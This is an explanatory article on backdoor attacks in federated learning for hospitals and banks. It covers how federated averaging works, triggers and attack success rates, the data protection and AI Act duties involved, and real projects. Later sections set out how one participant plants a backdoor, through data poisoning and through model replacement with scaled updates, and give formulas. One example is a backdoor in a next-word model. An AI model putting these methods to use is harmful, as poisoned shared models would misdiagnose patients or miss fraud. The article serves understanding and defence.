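# Backdoor attacks on federated learning in hospitals, banks and other regulated sectors

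## How federated learning works and what a backdoor is

Federated learning lets several data holders train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Each holder trains the model on its own records and sends out only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos and messages on them are useful for training but are private and often large. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, note that other groups have since built systems that train on the medical records of several hospitals or the fraud data of several banks.

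In federated learning, no one else can inspect a participant's data, so a dishonest participant can train a backdoor into the shared model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. On all other inputs, the model works as its owners expect.

### One training round

Take ten hospitals that want a classifier for chest scans, a model that labels each scan "healthy" or "diseased". One party runs the server, the computer that coordinates the work. Training then goes in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a template that most systems follow:

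1. The server chooses the participants for the round and sends each of them the current shared model.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own data, often in several passes, and ends up with a slightly different local model.
3. Each participant returns an update: the difference between its local model and the model it received. The scans stay where they are.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model, and begins the next round with the result.

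A model for phones typically needs between 500 and 10,000 such rounds.

The usual way to do step 4 is federated averaging, the rule that McMahan and colleagues introduced. It gives more weight to participants with more data:

$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{d_i}{d}\,\bigl(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\bigr)$$

Here $G^t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, written as a list of parameters, and $G^{t+1}$ is the shared model after the round. The round has $m$ participants. $L_i^{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s local model after training, so the bracket is that participant's update. Participant $i$ trains on $d_i$ examples, and $d$ is the total, $d_1 + \dots + d_m$.

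Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter. They hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The parameter starts at 0.50, and local training moves it to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. The updates are therefore +0.10, 0 and −0.30. Their weighted sum is 0.06 + 0 − 0.03 = 0.03, so the new shared value is 0.53. The smallest hospital had the largest update, but its weight of 0.1 reduced its contribution to −0.03.

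Some work on attacks uses equal weights. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) replaces each weight $d_i/d$ with $\eta/n$, where $n$ is the number of participants in the whole federation, including those who sit out the round, and $\eta$ is a "global learning rate" that sets how far the shared model moves. If $\eta = n/m$, the new shared model is the plain average of the local models. A smaller $\eta$ moves it only part of the way toward that average.

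Averaging the parameters of separate neural networks doesn't generally produce a usable model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending all participants the same model.

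The server cannot observe what happens between steps 1 and 3. It has no access to the scans, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the frameworks of the time did not verify that participants had trained correctly. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. The averaging formula does not account for whether an update is honest. Researchers have proposed many replacements for it, but adoption has been slow. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms from industry and academia. All 14 offer federated averaging, and 11 have no stated protection against malicious updates.

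### Organisations and phones

Ten hospitals and a hundred million phones can train a model using the same four steps, but the two federations differ greatly. Researchers call training among a few organisations cross-silo and training among large numbers of devices cross-device. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 to 100 organisations | A million to ten billion devices |
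| Taking part in one round | Usually most or all of them | 50 to 5,000 devices, so half a percent at the very most |
| Identity | The server can address each participant by name | The server uses no device identifiers |
| Rounds per participant | Potentially every round | Probably one in the whole training run |

Organisations in a cross-silo project generally know their partners, since somebody has to negotiate the project with each of them, while phone owners in cross-device training are strangers to one another. Among ten hospitals with equal amounts of data, each has a tenth of the weight in every round, while a single phone has perhaps a thousandth of the weight in one round and then drops out. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that an attacker who controls one participant may be insignificant in cross-device training but could have enormous influence in cross-silo training.

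Real hospital federations tend to be small. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) compares what existing medical platforms have run. The clear exception is FeTS, a project on outlining tumours in MRI scans, which trained across 71 sites and 6,314 cases. The German network RACOON has its software in all 38 of the country's university hospitals, but its published federated training used six of them and 582 lung scans. FLIP, the paper's own platform, linked one site in the United Kingdom with one in Thailand and used synthetic X-rays. The paper also cites a review of 107 healthcare studies, of which only ten reported real deployment across clinical sites. Much of what researchers know about federated learning in medicine therefore comes from simulations, in which one team splits a dataset into pretend hospitals.

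Cross-device training has a longer record in production. Google, Apple and Meta have all built such systems, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), and Google trains models for its Android keyboard with a method that can combine updates from thousands of phones per round. Daly and colleagues describe a newer Google system, already in use for that keyboard, in which phones no longer train models but encrypt their training data and upload it. Special server hardware decrypts the data only for programs that Google has published in advance. An attacker who controls a phone in such a system could still send bad data, but would have no model update to tamper with.

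All of this assumes that participants hold the same kind of record about different people. In vertical federated learning, they hold different facts about the same people, as a local bank and a local shop with many shared customers would. The parties exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of model parameters. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) presents a backdoor attack on vertical federated learning too.

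### A mark that makes a scan "healthy"

An attacker could train the chest-scan classifier to label a scan "healthy" whenever a small white square appears in the lower left corner, even if the scan shows a tumour. A hospital that tests the model on its ordinary scans would find nothing wrong. The square is the trigger, the pattern or property of an input that activates a backdoor.

To plant such a behaviour, the attacker adds the trigger to a small fraction of the training examples, gives those examples the label the attacker wants, and leaves the rest unchanged (*Beyond Corner Patches*, 2026). The model then learns to associate the square with the label "healthy", because the square is a very reliable clue to that label in the training data.

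Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model treats as the attacker wants. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, define it so that inputs whose correct label is already the attacker's label do not count:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\bigl[f(x \oplus \tau) = y^{*} \;\big|\; y \neq y^{*}\bigr]$$

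In this formula, $f$ is the model, $x$ is a scan and $y$ is its true label. The trigger is $\tau$, the sign $\oplus$ means adding the trigger to the scan, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, here "healthy".

Suppose the hospitals test the model on 1,000 ordinary scans and it gets 940 right, so its clean accuracy is 94%. Someone who knows about the square then adds it to 200 scans of ill patients, and the model labels 190 of them healthy, so the attack success rate is 95%. Scans of healthy people are left out of this second test because "healthy" is already the correct label for them. Researchers can measure the attack success rate in an experiment because they know the trigger. Hospitals under a real attack wouldn't know it, so they could measure only clean accuracy.

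Even without an attack, the attack success rate is usually above zero. A classifier that already misses 8% of diseased scans would show a success rate of about 8% for an attack meant to make it miss them. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) measured this background rate in an image classifier before attacking it. One attack aimed to make the model mistake circles for donuts, and the untouched model already did so for 3 of 500 circles, or 0.6%. When the attack was a backdoor instead, its success rate rose steadily with the strength of the attack, while final clean accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the run without an attack. In a hard diagnostic task the background rate could be large, and a reported success rate of 30% would then mean little without it.

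A trigger can be a feature that an image already has, in which case the attacker doesn't need to do anything after training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced backdoors of this kind, which they call semantic backdoors. One of their examples is a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The medical equivalent would be a feature visible in some patients' scans, such as a certain type of implant.

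### What a backdoor is not

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy in general, which makes it much easier to notice than a backdoor. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that routine monitoring of accuracy and similar measures usually exposes it. A backdoor barely changes those measures. However, Avent and colleagues explain that a trigger present in every test input turns a backdoor into an untargeted attack. If the trigger were a caption that one hospital's scanner prints on every image, the classifier would fail at that hospital from the first day.

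An attacker can also leave training alone and alter only the inputs to a finished model. Researchers call this evasion, and the altered inputs adversarial examples. For example, faint, carefully computed noise can make a model mislabel a scan that looks unchanged to a doctor. Unlike a backdoor, which adds a new error to the model, evasion exploits errors the model already makes. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the later inputs. That is true of the white square but not of semantic backdoors, where the attacker doesn't alter the later inputs.

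Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that an attacker who has to alter the image anyway could skip the poisoning and use an adversarial example, so a backdoor with an added mark is strictly the weaker attack. They have a point about what is possible, but they understate the backdoor's convenience. Once it is in place, anyone who can paste a square onto an image can use it, with no computation and no access to the model's parameters.

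### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

A participant can interfere with training by tampering with either the training data or the update. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data, and the hospital's normal software trains on it as usual. For example, a technician with access to the image archive could add the square to a few hundred scans of ill patients and change their labels to "healthy". The software would compute the update correctly, but from falsified data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training software and changes the update itself, for instance by multiplying it so that it counts for more in the average.

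Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because poisoned data always reach the server as an update. They suspect that model poisoning is the stronger attack, though they knew of no formal proof. They add that many more participants may be able to poison data than to tamper with updates. How worried a hospital should be by an experiment depends greatly on which of the two attacks it assumes.

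### Hospitals with different patients

Even honest participants send different updates, because their data differ. Papers call such data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed) or heterogeneous. Hospital data differ in nearly all the ways that Avent and colleagues distinguish. A cancer centre has a far higher share of diseased scans than a screening clinic. Scans from a children's hospital show smaller bodies, whatever the diagnosis. The same disease can look different at a hospital where patients tend to seek care late, and two radiology departments may label the same faint shadow differently. Some hospitals also have many more scans than others. Avent and colleagues found that most experiments up to 2019 had imitated only the first of these differences, the unequal share of each label, by splitting an existing dataset unevenly.

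Heterogeneous data make training harder, but federated models can still be useful. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 160 articles that compared federated models with models trained on pooled data. When both were good enough for clinical use, their performance typically differed by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. When a hospital's own data were not enough to produce a usable model, training with other hospitals brought median gains of 7.6 to 27 points.

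Attackers are hard to spot because honest local models also vary. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe these models as overfitted to small local datasets, individually inaccurate and noticeably different from one another, with averaging evening out the differences. An update that stands out may come from an attacker or from an honest participant with unusual data, such as a children's hospital.

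## Why hospitals and banks need confidentiality, integrity and trust together

The ten hospitals that train a chest-scan classifier together need confidentiality, integrity and trust. Confidentiality means that nobody outside a hospital learns anything about its patients from the training. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model and that it labels scans the way honest training taught it to. Because a hospital can't check everything itself, it also needs trust, which means having good reason to believe that the server, the other hospitals and the software behave as agreed.

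A federation can have confidentiality, integrity or trust without the other two. Ten hospitals could keep every scan secret and still end up with a classifier that labels tumours "healthy" whenever a white square appears in the image. Pooling their scans and having independent radiologists inspect each one would greatly improve integrity, but might break the law on patient data. Even a confidential, untampered model is of little use if no hospital can show its regulator, or its own doctors, why they should rely on it.

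Federated learning helps most with confidentiality, because the records stay where they are. The averaging formula doesn't protect integrity, and in one respect federation makes integrity harder to protect. The keeper of a pooled archive could open the scans and notice hundreds of white squares. In a federation, nobody can compare one participant's data with another's or check the quality of the whole training set, as Spain's data protection authority, AEPD (2025), and the European Data Protection Supervisor point out in their joint paper, *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*. A pooled archive requires a great deal of trust in its keeper. A federation requires less trust in the server but some trust in every participant, because any of them can alter the shared model.

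Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, where they compare federated learning with the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They see it as an effective answer to privacy concerns, but find that its decentralisation limits oversight, transparency, robustness and fairness. They call the research on poisoning a "cat-and-mouse" game, in which researchers design attacks to get round existing defences and then defences against the latest attacks.

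### The rules against pooling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Health data belong to a special category, which an organisation may process only if it has a legal basis and also meets one of a short list of exemptions. A hospital that copies its scans to a common archive has to justify the copying, and whoever runs the archive has to justify what they then do with the scans. The GDPR also requires data minimisation, meaning that an organisation uses no more personal data than it needs for its purpose.

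Federated learning helps on both counts because it needs no common archive. The AEPD and the European supervisor add that, without one, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. They also think federated learning can help an organisation show that its plans are proportionate, as it must in the impact assessment the GDPR requires for risky processing. But the hospital must still comply with the GDPR, because training on local scans is itself processing of personal data. It needs a legal basis for the training, and it must be open with patients and secure the data properly.

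In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use patient records for treatment, payment and its own operations. For research, the hospital generally needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The rule doesn't cover de-identified data. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Removing listed identifiers suits tables of records, but a model update has no column of names to delete, so expert determination seems more natural for federated learning.

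The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will open many health records to research from 2029. A research team will need a permit from a national body and will have to work on the data inside a secure computing environment. The team may take out only results that contain no personal data. If it trains a model there, it will therefore have to settle whether the trained model is personal data.

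Banks must follow secrecy rules as well as data protection law. Swiss law makes it a crime for bank employees to reveal a client's secrets. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act generally requires a bank to give customers notice and a chance to object before it shares their details with an unrelated company, except to prevent fraud. Sharing data to detect money laundering is harder, because an American bank that reports a customer to the authorities as suspicious must keep the report secret, and such reports are the kind of label a shared detection model would learn from. A separate programme lets banks tell each other about their suspicions, but not share the reports.

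### Are updates and trained models personal data?

Much depends on whether an update or a trained model still counts as personal data. If an update does, a hospital that sends one to the server is disclosing patient data, though far less than if it sent the scans.

The AEPD and the European supervisor say personal data may occur in the local training, the exchanged updates and the finished model. They advise against assuming that updates or models are anonymous and recommend assessing both case by case. They judge that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated and works for only a fraction of the data. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly advises organisations to begin with an impact assessment and to ask whether the method could indirectly expose identifiable information, according to UKAuthority's *ICO provides considerations for use of federated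 learning*.

For finished models, the main European text is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR. The Irish authority had asked it whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and the board answered that it is not. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce them. The board regards a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of two events is insignificant, given all the means that people are reasonably likely to use:

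- someone extracts data about a person in the training set directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

National authorities decide each case, and the EDPB expects that most models will need a thorough evaluation. It gives particular weight to techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. It also warns that withstanding well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download. A federated model falls between the two, because the public may never see it but every participant usually holds a full copy of the parameters. A hospital therefore has to consider what the other participants could extract from those parameters.

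The same opinion covers models trained unlawfully. If one hospital had no legal basis for using its scans and the shared model retains personal data, another hospital should make an appropriate check of how the model was developed before using it. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Participants therefore have a legal interest in each other's conduct even when nobody is attacking the model.

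The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, centre on the idea that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital might send excerpts from patient records, without identifying details, to an independent research institute. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. If an organisation only processes data on another's behalf, the data's status for both is judged from the other organisation's perspective.

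By this reasoning, whether an update counts as personal data for the server's operator depends partly on the operator's legal role. If a company only averages updates on the hospitals' instructions, any update that is personal data for a hospital is also personal data for the company. An independent operator could argue that it has no realistic way of linking an update to a patient. That argument would have to account for rogue employees and cybercriminals, since the EDPB includes them among the people whose abilities may count. The EDPB also cautions against dismissing an attack because nobody seems to have a motive, and it gives a ban in a contract less weight than a ban in law.

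The draft also contains a test that a hospital could apply to its own updates. Let $D$ be the hospital's dataset and $D'$ the same dataset without one patient. Let $A(D)$ and $A(D')$ be the updates the hospital would release from each dataset. If someone can infer a fact about the patient equally well from $A(D)$ and $A(D')$, the inference doesn't come from that patient's data.

Suppose an outsider uses the hospital's update to guess, with 70% confidence, that a certain heavy smoker has lung disease. If an update computed without his scan supports the guess equally well, the guess reflects only what is true of smokers in general. If the confidence drops to 50%, the original update revealed something about him. To run this test, the hospital would have to retrain the model for every patient it wanted to check.

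None of this is settled law. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). EU governments are also discussing changes to the GDPR itself. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October they agreed to keep the definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The article would follow the same idea that data can be personal for the sender but anonymous for an independent recipient. Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

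### Duties against tampering

The GDPR and HIPAA also require organisations to protect the integrity of personal data, but that duty concerns records. A technician who pastes white squares into the image archive clearly violates it, but it may not apply when an attacker alters only the model update, because patients' records stay intact.

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, and its Article 15 sets requirements for their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including data poisoning (manipulation of the training data set) and model poisoning (manipulation of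 "pre-trained components used in training").

This wording fits federated learning awkwardly. Researchers use "model poisoning" to mean tampering with an update, whereas the Act uses it to mean tampering with a pre-trained component, such as a general image model that the hospitals start from. Under a literal reading, a falsified update from one of the ten hospitals is neither a training data set nor a pre-trained component. A lawyer could argue that each round's shared model is a pre-trained component for the next round, or could rely on the article's general requirement of robustness. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes members of the federation, who have permission to take part in training but not to plant a backdoor. The text doesn't rule out a reading that lets developers ignore insiders, though that would be a strange result.

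Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in these provisions. They interpret robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance. A backdoor is an unusual disruption because the model performs normally on scans without the trigger.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates:

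- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, among which the National Law Review lists credit assessment;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. A model of device that is lawfully on the market before the new obligations apply to it can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't materially change. It is unclear whether another hundred rounds of federated training would count as such a change.

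These duties do not cover fraud detection, a task for which banks have tried federated learning. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but expressly exempts AI that detects financial fraud. For fraud detection, banks have to look to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires financial firms to protect the integrity of their data and systems, test their defences and keep control over the technology suppliers they depend on. A bank in a federation would presumably have to treat the server's operator as such a supplier. How DORA applies to a falsified update from another bank is less clear, because that bank is neither a supplier nor an ordinary intruder.

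In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider and gives medical diagnosis as an area at risk. A manufacturer that wants to keep training a device after approval can submit a plan for the changes in advance, including how it will test them. Such a plan would suit a federation that trains in repeated rounds, but how well it protects against a backdoor depends on what the tests can detect.

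American banks have long put a similar emphasis on testing. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, which set a pattern for the industry. The agencies called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by competent people independent of the developers. Reviewers were to examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its output with actual outcomes. This is a sensible way to find unintentional errors, but comparing output with outcomes is a test of accuracy, and a backdoored model can pass it.

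### Why a backdoored model passes an accuracy test

An accuracy test runs the model on inputs for which the tester knows the correct labels. If a share $p$ of these inputs carries the trigger, the measured accuracy $A$ is

$$A = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

where $a$ is the model's clean accuracy and $b$ its accuracy on inputs with the trigger. The trigger inputs therefore lower the measured accuracy by $p(a-b)$. An attacker who chooses a white square can expect $p = 0$, because ordinary scans have no such square. The test then measures $a$ and nothing else.

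A semantic backdoor, whose trigger occurs naturally, affects the measured accuracy, but often too little to notice. Suppose one patient in 500 has a certain implant. The classifier is right on 94% of other scans, but it labels every scan with the implant "healthy", which is correct for 40% of them. Accuracy therefore falls by 0.002 × (0.94 − 0.40) ≈ 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. With 2,000 test scans, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about half a point. Even with 100,000 scans, the drop would be only about 1.5 times the typical chance variation, and the hospitals would have no untampered model for comparison. A random test set of only 500 scans has a 37% chance of containing no scans with the implant.

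Testing the model separately on patients with implants would expose the problem, but someone has to think of checking that group. In a federation, most of the test data may also include no such patients. If only one of ten hospitals uses the implant, the other nine can test the model on all their scans without activating the backdoor.

Searching for an artificial trigger is even harder. A black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels has 512 versions, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49,284 places to put it, which makes about 25 million candidates for this shape alone. A tester doesn't need to try them all, since a slightly wrong trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor too, but the tester also has no reason to assume that the trigger is a small square.

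One of the quality checks that AEPD and the European supervisor describe has the same weakness. The server adds one participant's parameters to the shared model and tests it again. If the predictions improve, the server treats that participant's training data as good. A malicious hospital with thousands of genuine scans and a few hundred doctored ones could well pass, because the genuine scans improve the model. Their paper describes data poisoning as an attack that biases a system and reduces its performance, which fits untargeted poisoning much better than a backdoor.

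Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the developer of a backdoored classifier could truthfully declare 94%.

### What each participant has to believe

Because tests leave so much unverified, a hospital has to trust that the server averages the updates correctly and sends everyone the same model, and that its operator doesn't search individual updates for information about patients. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Trustworthy Federated Learning* that an attacker who controls the server could leak the local and shared models or make them unusable. Such an attacker could also plant a backdoor without any participant's help, because the server produces the model that everyone receives.

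A hospital needs the other participants to use honest data, label it carefully and keep their computers reasonably secure. AEPD and the European supervisor warn that attackers can target the least secure participant, so nine well-protected hospitals may suffer from the poor security of the tenth. Both authorities consider the problem worse when the participants are phone owners, who generally lack the expertise and resources that organisations can put into security.

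Participants may also be dishonest without being hostile. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues discuss free riders, who join to get the finished model but contribute no data of their own. Free riders can go undetected for a while, which shows that an update is weak evidence of the training behind it.

Participants often all run the same software, and few hospitals have the staff to review it. They have to trust that it sends out only the update and that it computes the update from the intended data. They may also accept a starting model from elsewhere, which could contain a backdoor before the first round. This is the case that Article 15's definition of model poisoning covers best. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at audits and code review reports when they judge whether a model is anonymous. A competent code review could also help with integrity, although it would not detect a participant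 who secretly runs different software.

Vertical federated learning still requires trust after training. When a bank and an insurer use a model they trained this way, each computes part of the answer for every new case, and a coordinator combines the parts. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call this a "double black box" because neither the partial outputs nor their combination can be inspected, and they know of no research on how a person could oversee it. A loan officer who doubts a result would struggle to find out which company's part was responsible.

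More confidentiality can also mean more reliance on trust. Secure aggregation protects patients by hiding individual updates from the server, but this also removes whatever chance the server had of noticing an odd one.

### What real projects have done

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions around the world trained a model called EXAM to predict, from vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-rays, how much oxygen a patient with symptoms would need. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan et al., 2021) reports that EXAM's average area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.92 for outcomes 24 and 72 hours after a patient's arrival. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome above one without it. Across the sites, EXAM's AUC was on average 16% higher than that of models each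 institution had trained on its own data. To guard against reconstruction of patient data, the team also tried sending only part of each update, and the model still performed well.

FeTS, the 71-site project on brain tumours, dealt with a disease too rare for most hospitals to collect enough cases alone. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati et al., 2022) reports that the project's model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target, and 23% better at outlining the tumour's full extent. The project's software was based on Intel's OpenFL, which can use digital certificates to confirm which site is connecting. Certificates keep outsiders from joining the federation but don't detect dishonest updates from genuine members.

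The best-known financial example comes from Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. In 2025 it reported on experiments with 13 banks and several technology companies, including Google Cloud. In one, the participants combined federated learning with other privacy techniques to train a model to spot unusual transactions. Swift said the model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Google Cloud had earlier described a design in which each bank's data stay with the bank and model updates are combined in trusted execution environments, hardware that shields a computation even from the operator of the machine. Such hardware can protect confidentiality and help prove that the server runs the agreed program, but it can't detect whether a bank has falsified its transactions before training.

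The experiment used ten million artificial transactions, so no bank had to expose its customers' data. Because the transactions were artificial, the result is only weak evidence of how well the model would detect fraud in real payments. It also does not show what would happen if one of the 13 banks were dishonest.

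## How one participant can plant a backdoor

The simplest way for a dishonest hospital to plant a backdoor is to add the white square to some of its scans, relabel them "healthy" and train as usual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach, and it did badly in their experiments. Averaging cancelled most of the poisoned update, and the shared model soon lost what remained of the backdoor.

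### Why simple poisoning fades

Suppose ten hospitals with equal amounts of data share a model, and one of its parameters is 0.50. Nine honest hospitals each propose a change of +0.01. The tenth wants a backdoor that works only if this parameter is near 0.90, so it proposes +0.40. The average change is (9 × 0.01 + 0.40) / 10 = 0.049, which moves the parameter to 0.549, about an eighth of the way to 0.90.

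The parameter's value in later rounds depends on whether honest training needs it. Suppose it does, and every honest hospital's local training ends at 0.51. If the attacker stops, the parameter returns to 0.51 in the next round. If the attacker keeps proposing 0.90, each round again averages nine values of 0.51 and one of 0.90, so the parameter gets no further than 0.549.

Now assume honest training doesn't change the parameter. Each round then closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the parameter reaches about 0.76 after ten rounds and 0.88 after thirty. Honest training keeps correcting some of a real network's millions of parameters but hardly changes others, so a patient attacker can make some progress with ordinary, unmultiplied updates.

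A hospital can spread an attack over many rounds more easily than a phone can. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let one poisoned participant out of 100 take part in a single round, data poisoning alone failed to introduce the backdoor. *Beyond Corner Patches* tests a set-up much closer to a hospital federation, in which eight participants all train in every round. Two of them were malicious and did not multiply their updates. Under plain averaging, simple local poisoning still reached attack success rates of 77% and 92% on two networks that classify hair colour, and 97% on one that reads traffic signs. Two participants out of eight have a quarter of the weight, which is more than one hospital in ten would have. Even so, dilution by honest updates seems to be weak protection in a small federation whose members train in every round.

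### Model replacement

In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues published a much faster method, which they called model replacement. The attacker trains a model $X$ that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. It then scales up its update so that averaging produces a new shared model that is approximately $X$.

Their averaging rule multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, the server's learning rate divided by the number of participants. To turn the shared model $G^t$ into exactly $X$, the attacker would have to send the update

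$$u = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t) \;-\; \sum_{\text{others}} (L_i^{t+1} - G^t)$$

The last term is the sum of the other participants' updates, which the attacker can't see. Late in training these updates mostly reflect quirks of local data and nearly cancel out. The attacker therefore ignores them and sends its own change multiplied by $n/\eta$.

For the ten hospitals, $n/\eta$ is 10, so the attacker sends +4.00 instead of +0.40. The average is then (0.09 + 4.00) / 10 = 0.409, and the parameter moves from 0.50 to 0.909. The extra 0.009 comes from the honest hospitals' updates, which the attacker could not subtract.

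If the server weights hospitals by their number of scans, the factor by which an attacker must multiply its change depends on its share of the scans. A hospital with 60% of them would need a factor of only 1.7, while one with 5% would need a factor of 20. Participants may also lie about how much data they have. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, uses equal weights so that an attacker can't gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

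Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the training images among 100 simulated participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attacker multiplied its update by 100, aiming to make the model label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. A single malicious update raised the attack's success rate to almost 100%. The rate then declined gradually, and accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer. However, the test for each feature used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs.

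Their other experiment used posts by 83,293 Reddit users to train a model that predicts the next word, as a phone keyboard does. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single update could plant ten such backdoors together, each with a success rate of at least 90%, while reducing the model's normal accuracy by less than 1%.

Model replacement also needed far fewer malicious participants than data poisoning, by a factor of at least 50. To reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50% in the word-prediction task, an attacker using model replacement had to control about 8 participants. For data poisoning, the paper's introduction gives 400, but its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

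Backdoors tended to last a long time if they were planted when the model had nearly finished learning. Those planted early in training tended to disappear quickly, because honest participants were still learning the same common patterns and their combined update was large.

### Why multiplied updates stand out

In the ten-hospital example, the attacker sends +4.00 while everyone else sends +0.01. A real update has millions of entries, and the usual measure of its size is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying an update by ten multiplies its length by ten, whatever backdoor it contains. A server that can see individual updates could therefore find the attacker by comparing the lengths of the ten updates.

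Dao and colleagues found that a one-round attack with multiplied updates had a success rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, but 0.0% when the server limited the size of each update. In their survey *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2025) also judge model replacement weak against defences because it amplifies parameters.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that a federation is supposed to accept unusual updates, since it exists to learn from diverse data, and that secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server anyway. The point about secure aggregation is serious, but the one about diversity is less convincing when the attacker relies on multiplying an update by ten or a hundred. A children's hospital may well send an update that points in an unusual direction, but it would rarely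 have an honest reason to send one ten times as long as the others.

Model replacement nevertheless remains a standard test. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which proposes a more secure way to combine participants' contributions, takes a backdoor planted by model replacement as its primary threat. Stopping this attack is a reasonable minimum test for a defence, but it is weak evidence that the defence would also stop an attacker who sends updates of normal size for fifty rounds.

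### How long a backdoor lasts

Once the attacker stops, training by the honest participants begins to erase the backdoor. Researchers measure its lifespan by how many more rounds the attack success rate stays above a threshold, usually 50%.

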